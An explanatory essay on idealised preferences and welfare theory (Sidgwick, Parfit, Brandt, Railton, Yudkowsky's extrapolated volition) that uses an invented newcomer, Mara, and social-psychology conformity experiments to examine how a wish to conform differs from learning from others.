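# Idealised preferences under reflection, and the conflict between wanting to conform and valuing diversity

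## What it means to judge a life by idealised preferences

An idealised preference is what a person would want after some specified improvement, such as fuller information or longer thought. Ethics, metaethics (the study of what value is) and welfare economics all use the notion. It is meant to help someone, who may be a friend, a public official or the person herself, judge which of several lives would be best for her by her own values. People sometimes want things by mistake, and sometimes wish they wanted something else, so asking her what she wants is the obvious first step but may not be enough.

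The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's good as what he would now desire if he foresaw all the consequences of every course open to him and imagined them adequately. Sidgwick remarked that this definition goes beyond people's actual wants without bringing in any judgement of value. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, points out that Sidgwick then rejected it because a person who knew all the facts might still have irrational desires. Parfit's essay also set out the three kinds of theory that philosophers usually distinguish in this debate. Desire-fulfilment theories, which include idealised-preference theories, hold that the best life for someone is the one that best fulfils his desires. Hedonistic theories judge a life by its happiness instead. Objective list theories hold that things such as knowledge or being a good parent are good for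 people whether or not they want them.

### The basic terms

A preference is a comparison that a person makes between two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives its form as "A prefers X to Y", which differs from wanting X and from judging impersonally that X is better. Someone who would rather live by the sea than in the capital has a preference, even if she likes both. Preferences show which of two things a person wants more, which a plain list of desires leaves out. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) gives the example of a person who badly wants a good job and mildly wants a new bicycle. A theory that counts fulfilled desires scores one for either, but her preference for the job over the bicycle reflects that the job does more for her.

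A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that u(X) is greater than u(Y) exactly when the person prefers X to Y. If she ranks the sea above the capital and the capital above a suburb, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences, and so do 300, 20 and 1, because only the order matters. To measure how much more she likes one place than another, decision theorists ask about gambles. If she is indifferent between the capital for certain and a coin toss between the sea and the suburb, the capital lies halfway between them on her scale.

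No such numbers exist for a person who prefers ice cream to pie, pie to cake and cake to ice cream, or for one who has no view about some pair of options. She may have no view because she has not thought about it, because several rankings fit everything else she wants equally well, or, in the hardest cases, because she can find no common basis for comparing the two options. The encyclopedia's example of this last problem is a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. Reflection is a promising remedy only if she has not yet thought about the options, since it might then reveal a ranking that was implicit all along.

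A sub-utility is a numerical score for how well an outcome satisfies one of a person's several wants. The seaside town might score high for quiet and low for her career. Many philosophers and decision theorists take the overall preference to be the sum or some other combination of these scores. Others doubt that people have fixed weights for their wants. Robert Nozick held that a person gives reasons their weights in the course of deciding between them.

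A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, or about how to settle conflicts between them. For example, a smoker may prefer not to prefer smoking. The economist Amartya Sen emphasised such attitudes in 1977. John Harsanyi, another economist, had earlier argued that each person has two preference orderings, one ethical and one subjective. As *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) explains, Sen welcomed the distinction but saw that it gave no basis for choosing when the two orderings conflict. Sen proposed ranking the orderings themselves.

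An idealised preference is what a person would want after a specified improvement, and that improvement is called the idealisation procedure. Greaves and Lederman describe a man, Ahmed, who prefers to leave home at six because he thinks he must in order to catch the seven o'clock train. Leaving at half past six would be early enough, and he likes being at home, so his idealised preference is to leave at half past six. Richard Arneson's well-known version of the procedure is much more demanding. The person must deliberate thoroughly and calmly, with all the pertinent information and no errors of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that there seems to be no easy way to work out, from someone's present preferences and circumstances, what they would prefer after such a procedure.

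### Why actual preferences seem a poor standard

The case for idealising rests on examples in which a person's present wants seem wrong by their own standards. Carlsmith collects several in *On the limits of idealized values*. In one, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot built by mischievous aliens. If Alfred knew that, he would stop caring about it in this way. The correction is easy because it doesn't change his deeper concern for the happiness of creatures that can be happy. Taking a robot for a walk in the park doesn't serve that concern.

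A craving that the person disowns is harder to deal with. Parfit imagines an addictive drug that gives no pleasure. Its user wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and will be in pain if an hour passes without one, but the supply never runs out. If we score a life by adding up its fulfilled desires, each weighted by its strength, the many strong cravings he satisfies outweigh his mild regret at being an addict. The score then implies that whoever got him addicted made his life better, which almost nobody will believe.

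Parfit shows that we cannot ignore every desire a person would prefer not to have. Someone in agony has an intense desire to be out of that state, and would certainly prefer not to have that desire, since without it the state would not be painful. If the desire did not count, the agony would not be bad for him. Parfit's solution is to consult only global preferences, which are about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. These include the addict's preference not to live as an addict, but not each morning's craving. A meta-preference against a desire is therefore good evidence that something has gone wrong, but not enough reason by itself to ignore the desire.

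Carlsmith's Betty feels passionately about a cause, but she would reject her passion if she knew that it came from a desire to impress her friend Beatrice and to fit in with her peers. Her mistake is about her own motives, and she would drop the commitment because of its origin, even though the cause itself may be excellent. Carlsmith observes that Alfred's error is about means, whereas most of the other cases people cite in favour of idealising involve giving up things that a person seems to want for their own sake.

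Followers of David Hume have long objected to going that far. They hold that reason can criticise a want only when it depends on a false belief or clashes with the person's other wants. On that view, Alfred is open to criticism, but a well-informed person who loves strange things is not. Betty's case does not quite break the rule, but only because she would herself apply the standard by which her passion fails. Another person could learn that she took up a cause to please a friend and carry on unconcerned, and nothing in the facts would show that she was wrong to.

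### Value for an agent and welfare of a person

Two claims use idealised preferences, and they are easy to confuse. This section calls them the value claim and the welfare claim.

The value claim is about what an agent has reason to pursue. Carlsmith calls it idealizing subjectivism: something is intrinsically valuable relative to an agent if and only if, "and because", the agent would have certain attitudes towards it, such as desire, endorsement or commitment, after some idealisation procedure. The word "because" makes these attitudes the source of the value. If relieving pain were instead good whatever anyone thought of it, and a fully informed person wanted to relieve pain because she knew this, her wants would only track a value that was already there. A drawback of the value claim, which Carlsmith admits, is that someone who still wanted to eat bricks after idealisation, or was still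 indifferent to his own future agony, need not be making any mistake.

The welfare claim is about how well the agent's life goes for her. In its simplest form, it holds that one state of affairs is better for a person than another if and only if she prefers it. Greaves and Lederman set out three standard objections to this form. People's preferences can be circular, they can rest on misinformation, and some, such as those that lead people to give to charity, do not seem to concern their own good. The usual repairs are to count only preferences that are rational, informed and self-regarding. The rationality requirement must be minimal. If "rational" meant "wanting what is really good for you", the account would depend on some other theory of welfare to determine what is good for a person.

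That thinness creates a separate problem for the welfare claim. Parfit discusses John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. The man knows he could do important work in applied mathematics instead, but he still prefers counting grass. If his informed preference determines what is best for him, he should keep counting. Some readers accept this conclusion, while others take it as a reason to give up the theory.

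The value claim and the welfare claim have different implications when someone wants something for a stranger. Parfit describes meeting a stranger who is thought to have a fatal disease, and strongly wanting him to be cured. They never meet again, and Parfit never hears that the stranger later recovers. The value claim plausibly implies that the cure was worth wanting, and that Parfit would have had a reason to help bring it about if he could. But an unrestricted version of the welfare claim implies that Parfit's own life went better on the day the stranger recovered, which is hard to believe.

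Idealising a person's preferences further will not close the gap between what she wants and what is good for her. Even when calm, fully informed and clear-headed, she may want the stranger cured as much as before, or more. So the welfare claim needs a further rule about which preferences count, and that rule has proved hard to write. Parfit would count only desires about one's own life. Heathwood objects in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* that a sports fan's desire for the team to win is not about the fan's own life, yet for many people it is as strong as desires that are, and as much a part of who they are. When the team wins, that looks like a good thing in the fan's life. Heathwood concludes that the problem still has no generally accepted solution. Someone who knows what a person would ideally want may therefore know what that person has reason to aim at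 without knowing which life would be best for her.

### Reflective equilibrium

To say what someone would want "on reflection", we need an account of reflection. The most widely used one in moral philosophy is Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a person who starts from her considered judgements, the ones she makes when she is reasonably well informed, is not upset, and has nothing to gain from the answer. She looks for general principles that explain those judgements and extend them to new cases. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises one of them, and she continues until they agree.

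Carlsmith's example of Giovanni shows a single round of this. Giovanni thinks that it is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. He cannot consistently hold all three opinions. If he had to give one up, he would give up the last and conclude that the cases differ after all. Somebody else with the same three opinions might give up the second instead and stop buying suits.

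In a narrow equilibrium, the person changes her first judgements only a little, to smooth out irregularities. To reach a wide equilibrium, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and her beliefs about psychology, economics and the rest of the world. Rawls allowed that this might radically change her outlook, and called even firm convictions "provisional fixed points". No one could finish the wide version, since it ideally includes every relevant argument. Some who use the method treat equilibrium as a good way to find out what is valuable, while a defender of the value claim may hold that a thing is valuable relative to a person because she would endorse it in equilibrium.

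### Mara's choice

Mara is an invented person. She has moved to a close-knit town, and she feels drawn to care about what her neighbours care about. She also values there being people, herself included, who live by different convictions. She can live there in one of three ways:

- P: she adopts the town's values wholesale.
- Q: she joins its common life while keeping some convictions of her own.
- R: she lives apart, by her own convictions.

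Q may be the sensible compromise, but we don't yet know whether a life halfway between two wants would satisfy most of both or little of either. It is also unclear whether Mara's attraction to the town's values is a failing like Betty's. Betty would reject her passion if she saw where it came from, but Mara might understand the source of her attraction and be glad of it.

P raises a further difficulty because it would change the wants Mara is supposed to judge it by. Heathwood describes a more extreme case. A billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you. The offer includes a pill that will gradually make you want them all and stop missing your old life. Your old life is a good one, though some of your desires in it are unfulfilled. The offer is dreadful judged by the wants you have now, but a great success judged by the wants you would have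 after taking the pill.

Some theorists would judge every possible life by the person's actual desires, and others would judge each life by the desires she would have while living it. Heathwood has defended the second view, and an example of Parfit's supports it. Parfit stays home with *King Lear* instead of going to a party and never regrets it, but he would never have regretted going to the party either. If a lack of regret proved that he had chosen the better evening, each evening would be better than the other, which is absurd. Parfit avoids this by comparing how glad he would have been in each case. For Mara, this would mean asking how strongly she would endorse P from inside P, and R from inside R. The pill example shows the risk of relying on that comparison alone, since a thorough enough change in someone's desires could make almost any life score well.

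Judging Mara's options by her own values takes five steps.

1. Sort her wants. A wish to share her neighbours' values for its own sake is different from a belief that they know something she does not, and both differ from a hope of being liked.
2. Choose an idealisation procedure: decide what Mara is to learn, imagine or think through, and whether she may come out of it with new basic values.
3. Check whether the preferences that result would survive still more reflection by Mara, and whether she would have reached different ones by meeting the same arguments and experiences in another order.
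4. Combine the wants that conflict. This means scoring P, Q and R by each want that remains, putting the scores on a common scale and trading them off, which yields a ranking of what Mara would want overall.
5. Decide which of those wants count towards her welfare. Her wish that other people should live by different convictions may resemble the wish for the stranger's cure, and if it drops out, a different option may come top.

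## Separating a wish to conform from what a person learns from others

Suppose Mara's town cares deeply about its old wooden boatyard. The yard loses money every year, and the town pays to keep it open. After a few months in the town, Mara wants it kept open too. Before anyone can idealise that want, they need to know how she acquired it, because it could have at least four different origins.

She may think the yard is probably worth the money because her neighbours all think so, and they have lived beside the harbour for decades and know things she doesn't. She may want them to like her, and have noticed that newcomers who complain about the subsidy get left out. She may have come to love wooden boats herself after many evenings with people who love them. She has a conformity preference only if she wants to care about whatever the town cares about because she values sharing her neighbours'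 concerns for its own sake.

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), the social psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished between learning from others and trying to please them. They defined informational influence as an influence to accept what another person tells us as evidence about reality. Normative influence is an influence to conform to another's positive expectations, which bring good feeling when we meet them and alienation when we don't. The two usually occur together, but either can occur alone. A person can say things she disbelieves in order to agree with her friends, and she can take an opponent's opinion as evidence without any wish to agree with him. Their purest case of informational influence involves no other person to please. Someone judges which of two lines is longer, then changes his mind because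 a measuring instrument that has always been right gives the other answer.

Mara's love of boats and her wish to share the town's concerns fit neither definition well. If she came to love boats through other people's company, she has an acquired taste. Those people helped cause the want, but they aren't part of what she wants. She wants the boats to go on being built, and might still want this if everyone else lost interest. A conformity preference is partly about other people, so if the town gave up boats for football, she would want to care about football.

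### What full information would remove

Many idealisation procedures begin by giving the person all the relevant facts. If Mara is treating her neighbours' enthusiasm for the yard as evidence of its worth, she no longer needs that evidence once she has read the yard's accounts and counted its apprentices. She may find that the yard is a waste of money and stop wanting it open, or find that it is worth the money and go on wanting it open for her own reasons.

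However, she may have treated her neighbours' views as evidence about what is good, and not only about the accounts. If so, she might still need their judgement once she has the facts, unless the procedure's designer counts knowledge of what is good as information too.

Facts about the yard have much less effect on the other three wants. If Mara wants approval, with full information she will know exactly how her neighbours would treat her if she opposed the subsidy, which could make the want stronger. If she has come to love wooden boats, she may already know all about them. And a conformity preference need not rest on any false belief about boats or the town, so Mara, unlike Betty, might see where hers came from and keep it. A procedure that supplies only facts can therefore leave all three wants in place. Whether a conformity preference that survives should count towards her welfare is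 a separate question.

### Going along with a wrong answer

The best-known experiments on conformity used a task on which the group was obviously wrong. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes a version in which seven to nine male students sat in a classroom and said aloud which of three lines matched a standard line. The two wrong lines differed from the standard by between three quarters of an inch and an inch and three quarters. All but one of the students worked for the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 trials they gave the same wrong answer. The remaining student answered near the end, after hearing most of the others.

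People who match such lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time, but Asch's 123 subjects went along with the majority's wrong answer in 36.8% of cases. About a quarter never did so, while some did so nearly every time. A single opponent had little effect (3.6% errors), two had more (13.6%), and three had almost the full effect (31.8%). Enlarging the majority further, to as many as 15 people, added little.

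The interviews afterwards are more useful than the error rate for distinguishing the students' wants, because students yielded for different reasons that an observer could not have told from their answers alone. Some quickly decided that they were wrong and the others right, which is informational influence. Some took the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves and tried desperately to hide it. Others suspected that the majority were just following the first speaker, or had fallen for an optical illusion, but went along anyway.

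Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the reasons by changing the setting. They used 101 students in total and three confederates per session. Each student faced 24 wrong answers from the others over two series of trials. Students who sat face to face with the confederates made an average of 7.08 errors in the direction of the group. Students in separate booths, who pressed buttons and saw the others' supposed answers as lights, made 5.92. Asch's subjects who judged alone had averaged well under one error, so the group still had considerable influence on students in the booths. Deutsch and Gerard attribute much of this to informational influence, but they admit that many students in the booths had not realised their answers were anonymous.

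In a third arrangement, the students still sat in booths, but the experimenters told them that they belonged to a group and that the five most accurate of twenty groups would win theatre tickets. Errors rose to 12.47, although each error now hurt the group's chances. Seven of these fifteen students mentioned feeling obliged to the others, and nobody in the ordinary booths did. This looks like normative influence, though a student might also reasonably have trusted the others more once the others had a prize to win.

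People can also feel an obligation to themselves. Some students in the booths wrote their own answer on an erasable pad before they saw the others' answers, then wiped it off. They averaged only 3.90 errors, and those who wrote their answer on a signed sheet for the experimenter averaged 1.38. Deutsch and Gerard count a person's expectations of herself as a source of normative influence, so in their view the wish for approval can support independence as well as conformity.

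The basic effect has been replicated. In *The power of social influence* (2023), Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people recruited on the University of Bern's campus, each seated among five confederates. The error rate was 33% on the six trials where the confederates answered wrongly. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists this study under *Studies of independence and conformity*, along with one from Bosnia and Herzegovina that found a rate of 35.4%. Franzen and Mader also cite a meta-analysis of 44 close replications, in which the average was lower, at 25%.

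Franzen and Mader also paid about half of their participants one Swiss franc for each correct answer, and the error rate in this group fell to 25%. Payment helps separate the motives for conforming, because someone who follows the group for approval now loses money, while someone who thinks the group is right expects to gain. Baron and colleagues found both effects in an earlier, smaller experiment that Franzen and Mader review. Payment roughly halved conformity when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard. The Bern participants who still conformed when paid for correct answers may have doubted their eyes or valued fitting in at more than a franc.

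The same participants then answered five political questions aloud, after hearing the confederates all say yes or all say no to each. Among those who heard the group agree that trade unions should have more power, 72% also agreed, compared with 29% of those who heard the group disagree. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points. Unlike a judgement of length, an opinion about trade unions cannot be checked by measurement, so participants could hardly have discovered that the group was wrong in that way. But they were speaking in front of strangers, about general statements they may have thought little about, and the result does not show what they believed afterwards.

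### Conforming because actions reveal what a person is like

A whole town can behave alike even if nobody in it has any taste for conformity. The economist B. Douglas Bernheim showed how in a model of people who care about two things, their own enjoyment of what they do and their social status. In simplified form, each person chooses an action to maximise

enjoyment of the action + λ × status,

where λ is the weight that status has for her. Status in Bernheim (1994), in *A Theory of Conformity*, depends on what others think a person is like, and not directly on what she does. Since nobody can see her character, they infer it from her actions.

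Suppose the people of Mara's town differ in how much of their income they would like to give to the boatyard, and they look up to people of about average devotion to it. If λ is small, each gives the amount she prefers, and others can tell from her gift how devoted she is. If λ is large enough, people with quite different preferences all give the same amount, say 5%, even if they would rather give 3% or 7%. The standard is rigid because a small departure sends a strong signal. When nearly everyone gives exactly 5%, a neighbour who gives 4% looks like someone who cares much less than most, and loses a lot of esteem for a small saving. Bernheim's model can produce lasting customs as well as passing fads, and it suggests why subcultures develop with their own norms.

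If the townspeople could see one another's characters directly, a gift would no longer signal anything, and each person could give what she liked. Full information would therefore end the conformity, but only if everyone had it. If only Mara had it, her neighbours would still judge her by her gift. She may therefore still want to give 5% under an idealisation procedure that improves only her own knowledge, and someone applying the procedure may mistake her sensible response to other people's ignorance for one of her own values.

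Trying to win approval can also lead people to stand out. Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz, in *Strategic Conformity or Anti-Conformity to Avoid Punishment and Attract Reward* (2024), studied what people do when an evaluator will pick one member of their group, either for a reward such as a promotion or for a punishment such as a layoff. To detect a change, the researchers needed to know what each participant would have chosen without hearing from anyone. Asking the same question twice might have prompted people to be consistent, so they inferred that choice using transitivity. Someone who prefers painting A to painting B, and B to painting C, should choose A over C. If she chooses C after seeing that the others did, she has moved towards the group.

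The 2020 working paper *Incentives for Conformity and Anticonformity* measures net conformity as the rate at which a participant switches towards the group minus the rate at which she switches away from it. When the group disagrees with her predicted choice, she can only stay put or move towards the group, and when it agrees, she can only stay put or move away. Suppose she switches on 15 of 50 choices of the first type and 5 of 50 of the second. Her rates are 30% and 10%, so her net conformity is 20 percentage points. The measure subtracts one rate from the other because people sometimes choose inconsistently for reasons unrelated to the group. Asch's experiment could not detect a wish to defy the majority, because a student who had one would have given the same correct answer as a student who ignored the majority.

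People conformed more when they might be punished and less when they might be rewarded. They actively moved away from the group only when a reward was possible, and then only in some circumstances. The evaluators mostly based their choices on how similar people were to them, and paid little attention to who stood out. In *Opportunistic conformism*, Charness, Naef and Sontuoso found that people followed a supposed majority more readily when doing so also raised their expected earnings. So if Mara blends in while the town is deciding whom to exclude, and speaks up when it is choosing a new councillor, she may have the same aim both times. Neither behaviour would show that she values agreement, or that she wants, as some people do, to be distinct for its own sake.

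Participants in the working paper's experiments conformed most on hard knowledge questions, where other people's answers are evidence. But they also conformed when choosing between paintings, where there was no correct answer to learn.

### When company changes a person's tastes

People may come to choose the same paintings for two broad reasons. One is that their tastes stay fixed and different, but they come to share beliefs about what a choice will reveal or what the local norm is. Economists mostly favour this kind of explanation, and Bernheim's model of status is an example. The other is that their tastes change. In *Understanding Conformity* (2015), Bernheim and Exley tried to tell these apart in laboratory experiments by looking at how behaviour converges over time, because the two explanations imply different paths. In a group where everyone already knows the norm and what a breach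 of it would signal, nobody has a new reason to change if tastes are fixed, but people may keep drifting together if tastes respond to company. Bernheim and Exley concluded that economists have focused too narrowly on beliefs. Their result makes it unsafe to assume that Mara's original tastes are intact and will reappear once she has the facts.

A brain scanner offers another way to check whether people have changed their tastes or only their answers. Zaki, Schirmer and Mitchell (2011), in *Social Influence Modulates the Neural Computation of Value*, asked 14 young men to rate the attractiveness of 180 women's faces from 1 to 7. After most ratings, each man saw what he believed was the average rating from several hundred other men. A computer had generated it, sometimes two or three points above his own rating and sometimes two or three below. About half an hour later, the men rated all the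 faces again in the scanner, without seeing peer ratings.

For faces the men had at first found equally attractive, ratings rose by 0.10 if the supposed peers had rated them higher and fell by 0.33 if the peers had rated them lower. Two regions whose activity rises with the value of food or money, the nucleus accumbens and the orbitofrontal cortex, also responded more to the faces peers had rated higher. The difference also appeared in the parts of these regions that responded when the same men won small sums of money, though not reliably in the left nucleus accumbens. The researchers argue that it is unclear how a wish to give the expected answer could change activity in these regions, so the men had probably come to value the faces differently.

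This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from 14 people whose ratings shifted by less than half a point on a seven-point scale. An earlier study by Berns and colleagues points the other way. Teenagers rated songs, learned how popular they were, and changed their ratings to match, but activity in the value regions did not change accordingly. Activity rose instead in regions the Berns team associated with anxiety about rejection. Zaki and colleagues suggest that teenagers may fear rejection more, and note that these teenagers re-rated the songs within seconds, while the popularity figures were fresh in their minds. The scans of the men count against mere compliance. But even if the men's valuations did change, the scans cannot show whether they acquired a new taste or treated their peers' ratings as evidence of how attractive a face was.

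Wanting something because a peer has it also differs from learning that it is good. *Understanding Mechanisms Underlying Peer Effects* describes a field experiment that separated the two among clients of a financial brokerage. Some investors learned nothing about a peer's choice, some learned only that the peer had chosen an asset, and others learned that the peer had chosen it and now owned it. Knowing about the peer's choice and knowing about the peer's ownership both had significant effects on what investors bought.

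*Conformity in the lab*, by Goeree and Yariv, provides the closest experimental evidence for a conformity preference. Before making a decision, participants could look at either an informative private signal or the choices of earlier participants who had not seen any private signal. Those earlier choices were worthless as evidence, but participants still asked to see them 34% of the time, and 88% of those who did followed them. Goeree and Yariv interpret this as an intrinsic taste for following others. Informational influence cannot explain the choice of anyone who understood the rules, though some participants may have misunderstood how little their predecessors knew. A taste for acting as others act in a laboratory is also much narrower than a wish to share a town's values.

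### Which position a conformist adopts

Mara wants to value what her neighbours value, but this doesn't settle what she wants to value when they disagree. Models often treat conformity as a pull towards the average. Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026), in *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions*, point out that nobody may hold the average opinion. If five people answer 0 and five answer 100, the average is 50, and someone who adopts it agrees with none of them.

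In their model, conformists favour opinions that lie in a cluster. Each opinion's isolation score is the sum of the distances to its nearest neighbours. Suppose the opinions are 0.5, 0.71, 0.75 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Counting two neighbours for each, 0.5 scores 0.46 because its neighbours are 0.21 and 0.25 away. The scores of 0.71, 0.75 and 0.9 are 0.23, 0.19 and 0.34. A person with no leaning towards or against conformity copies each opinion with probability one quarter. A conformist shifts probability towards opinions with below-average scores. With the strength of conformity set at 0.8, where zero means random copying, the probabilities are about 36% for 0.75, 34% for 0.71, 17% for 0.9 and 14% for 0.5. Someone who averaged the opinions would adopt 0.715 every time. The model can also give extra weight to the person's own first opinion.

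Denton and colleagues tested the cluster model on data from an experiment in which people estimated the correlation in a scatter plot, saw up to three other people's estimates, and could then revise their own. The model fitted better than averaging under many of the conditions they examined. Since a scatter plot has a correct answer, these people were probably using one another's estimates as evidence, and the result may not carry over to a wish to share values. But it does show that such a wish must specify whether its aim is to match the average view or a view that other people hold. If half the town loves the boatyard and the other half wants to sell it for housing, lukewarm support would put Mara near the average, but none of her neighbours would share her view, so she might have to pick a side to satisfy a preference for conformity.

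### Three tests for a single want

Mara can ask three questions about her wish to keep the yard open. Would she still have it if nobody could ever find out? Would she still have it if the town lost interest in boats? Would she still have it once she knew why the town cares? In simple cases, each possible source of the wish gives a different set of answers.

| Source of the want | In private | If the town loses interest | When she learns the town's reasons |
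|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | persists | weakens | depends on how good the reasons are |
| Approval | fades | fades | persists |
| Acquired taste | persists | persists | persists |
| Conformity preference | persists | shifts to the town's new concern | persists |

Checking whether a want persists in private is a weaker test of whether it is a wish for approval than it seems. Zaki and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly a hundred studies, including many based on Asch's lines, which found no difference in how far people agreed with others in public and anonymously. Many of those answers were so plainly wrong that the participants can hardly have believed them. People seem to imagine an audience even in private, so a want that persists there may still be a wish for approval. The test can also mistake other wants for a wish for approval. If Mara values taking part in a common project, an anonymous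 donation that nobody knows about may not appeal to her, even though she isn't looking for praise.

Imagining that the town changes its mind is useful mainly for spotting an acquired taste, because a change of mind is itself new evidence. Asch gave some subjects a partner who answered correctly for six trials, and with this support 18 of 27 subjects never yielded. When the partner then went over to the majority, the subjects' errors rose to about the level of people who had never had a partner. When he left the room for an appointment with the dean, errors rose less. In both cases the subject lost his ally, but a defection also suggests that the ally has seen a reason to switch. Mara should therefore imagine a change that doesn't suggest this. For example, the boat lovers might move away for work and football fans might buy their houses. If she finds that her concern would then move to football,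 her concern for the yard did not rest on her old neighbours' judgement.

She also needs to know whether the town has really changed. People often hide what they prefer in order to fit in. Duffy and Lafky give the example of someone who would like a piña colada but orders a beer because his colleagues are drinking beer. If enough people hide their opinions in the same way, the town can keep supporting the yard in public after most people have privately lost their enthusiasm for it. Mara would then see no change to respond to, and she could learn nothing from the test.

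If Mara wants to support the boatyard because she takes her neighbours' support as evidence of its value, learning their reasons should reveal this. If they think that the yard keeps the harbour from silting up, and it doesn't, she can stop relying on their judgement. But some of Asch's subjects yielded even though they suspected that the majority had been fooled, so Mara might still want to support the yard after learning that her neighbours are mistaken, without that want being a considered value. She may also need facts about her neighbours' preferences more than facts about the yard. In a theoretical study of people who want to fit in and who also learn from one another, Orzach (2026) identifies settings in which correcting their beliefs about what their peers prefer does more good than correcting their beliefs about the world. Perhaps each of Mara's neighbours is privately tired of the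 boatyard and supports it only because the others seem to love it. Her wish to share their values would then give her no reason to support the yard, but she couldn't discover this by learning about boats.

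## Choosing how to idealise a person's preferences

Reading the boatyard's accounts would take Mara an afternoon. She would then have fewer false beliefs but otherwise be the same person. She would change much more if idealisation required her to imagine in detail every life open to her, think for years, or become more like the person she hopes to be. Any of these procedures could change her choice between adopting the town's values wholesale (P), joining in while keeping some convictions (Q) and living apart (R), so someone has to decide how far to idealise her preferences.

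Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes actual, informed and ideal preferences. Actual preferences are the ones a person has. Informed preferences are those she can form with accurate information and considered judgement about her options. Ideal preferences are those she would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. The best-known procedures for idealising preferences are close to the ideal standard, but they differ in what they change about a person besides her knowledge.

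### Wants that survive the facts

The American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a want is rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy. In this process, the person repeatedly brings the relevant available facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they bear on what she wants. She reasons about them without logical mistakes and without advice from a therapist. Brandt counted a fact as available if the science of her day or public evidence could supply it, and as relevant if it would make a difference to the want. A want that fades during the process is irrational, while one that first appears during it is rational.

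Brandt asked for repetition because he thought that people acquire many wants by conditioning, and a conditioned want can outlast the belief that would justify it. A man who was bitten by a dog as a child may know that his neighbour's spaniel is harmless and still dread it. Telling him once more won't help, but repeatedly picturing the harmless dog might gradually remove his fear.

Suppose Mara's parents sent her out of the room whenever she disagreed with them, and she now wants to agree with whoever is near. Repeatedly imagining disagreements in which nobody sends her away could weaken this desire, and Brandt would then class it as irrational. But if she just likes sharing her neighbours' concerns, the same exercise may leave her desire to conform as strong as before. Brandt would not object to it then, because he judges desires only by how they respond to facts and logic.

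One drawback is that a prejudice too deep for any fact to shift passes the test as well as a considered conviction does. Brandt wanted to keep the test realistic, so he counted a want as irrational only to the extent that repeated exposure to the facts would actually diminish it. The philosopher Adrian Piper objects in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that "would" already refers to imagined cases, so Brandt has no real distinction between wants that would actually fade and wants that would conceivably fade. Nobody is going to put Mara through the treatment, so any claim about which of her wants would survive it rests on a guess about her psychology.

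### From an ideal self to an adviser

What an improved version of a person would want for her own life can be bad guidance for the actual person, whose life is different. If Mara knew everything about the town, she would have no use for a guide to its customs or an older neighbour who could explain its quarrels, but the real Mara needs both. A perfectly calm and well-informed Mara might want to speak against the boatyard subsidy at a public meeting, where the real Mara would lose her temper and make enemies.

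In 1986, another American philosopher, Peter Railton, therefore treated the improved self as an adviser. On his account, what is good for Mara is what a fully informed and rational Mara, thinking about the real Mara's situation, would want the real Mara to want. Murphy (1999) points out that Brandt and Sidgwick do not use such second-order desires. Even Sobel (1994), a leading critic, granted in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the change avoids equating the informed self's interests with the ordinary self's.

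An adviser's knowledge can lead to roundabout advice. For example, she may know that Mara's neighbours most quickly accept newcomers who aren't trying to please them. Because she wants Mara to be accepted, she would then want Mara not to want acceptance.

In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) argues that there are limits to what such an adviser could reasonably recommend. The adviser cannot want Mara to have a desire that would be irrational for her, so Mara must be able to acquire the new desire rationally. Whether she can depends on what the adviser could reliably convey to her. Suppose that only people who have spent thirty years in the town can see what is satisfying about P. The adviser can see it too, but if she can't convey it to Mara, she can't reasonably want Mara to want P for that reason.

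### Extrapolating a person

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asks what a very powerful AI should aim at if its builders want it to help humanity. He starts with a simple case in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone trying to help Fred would say that in some sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this want Fred's volition, as distinct from his decision to ask for box A, and extends the idea to cases where volition and decision differ much more.

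The extrapolated Fred knows more than the real one. He also thinks faster, which includes thinking longer and better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a simpler way after another week's thought, and prefer it. The extrapolated Fred is also more the person the real Fred wishes he were. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred says he must stop Steve from hurting people, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that would grow stronger over the years. With less hatred in him, Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition.

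When Yudkowsky extrapolates the preferences of humanity as a whole, he adds the condition that people had "grown up farther together", because nobody develops alone. This condition makes a large difference in Mara's case. If she spends the imagined twenty years of thinking in the town, she is exposed to the influence she is trying to assess, but if she spends them in solitude, she loses the people whose values she wants to share.

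A later statement of the theory, Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, describes the changes as more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-knowledge with some added self-control. It also distinguishes valid arguments from those that merely change someone's mind. One of its examples resembles Betty, who took up a cause to impress her friend. A man wants the law to ban green shoes and believes his motive is goodness. If he saw a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind.

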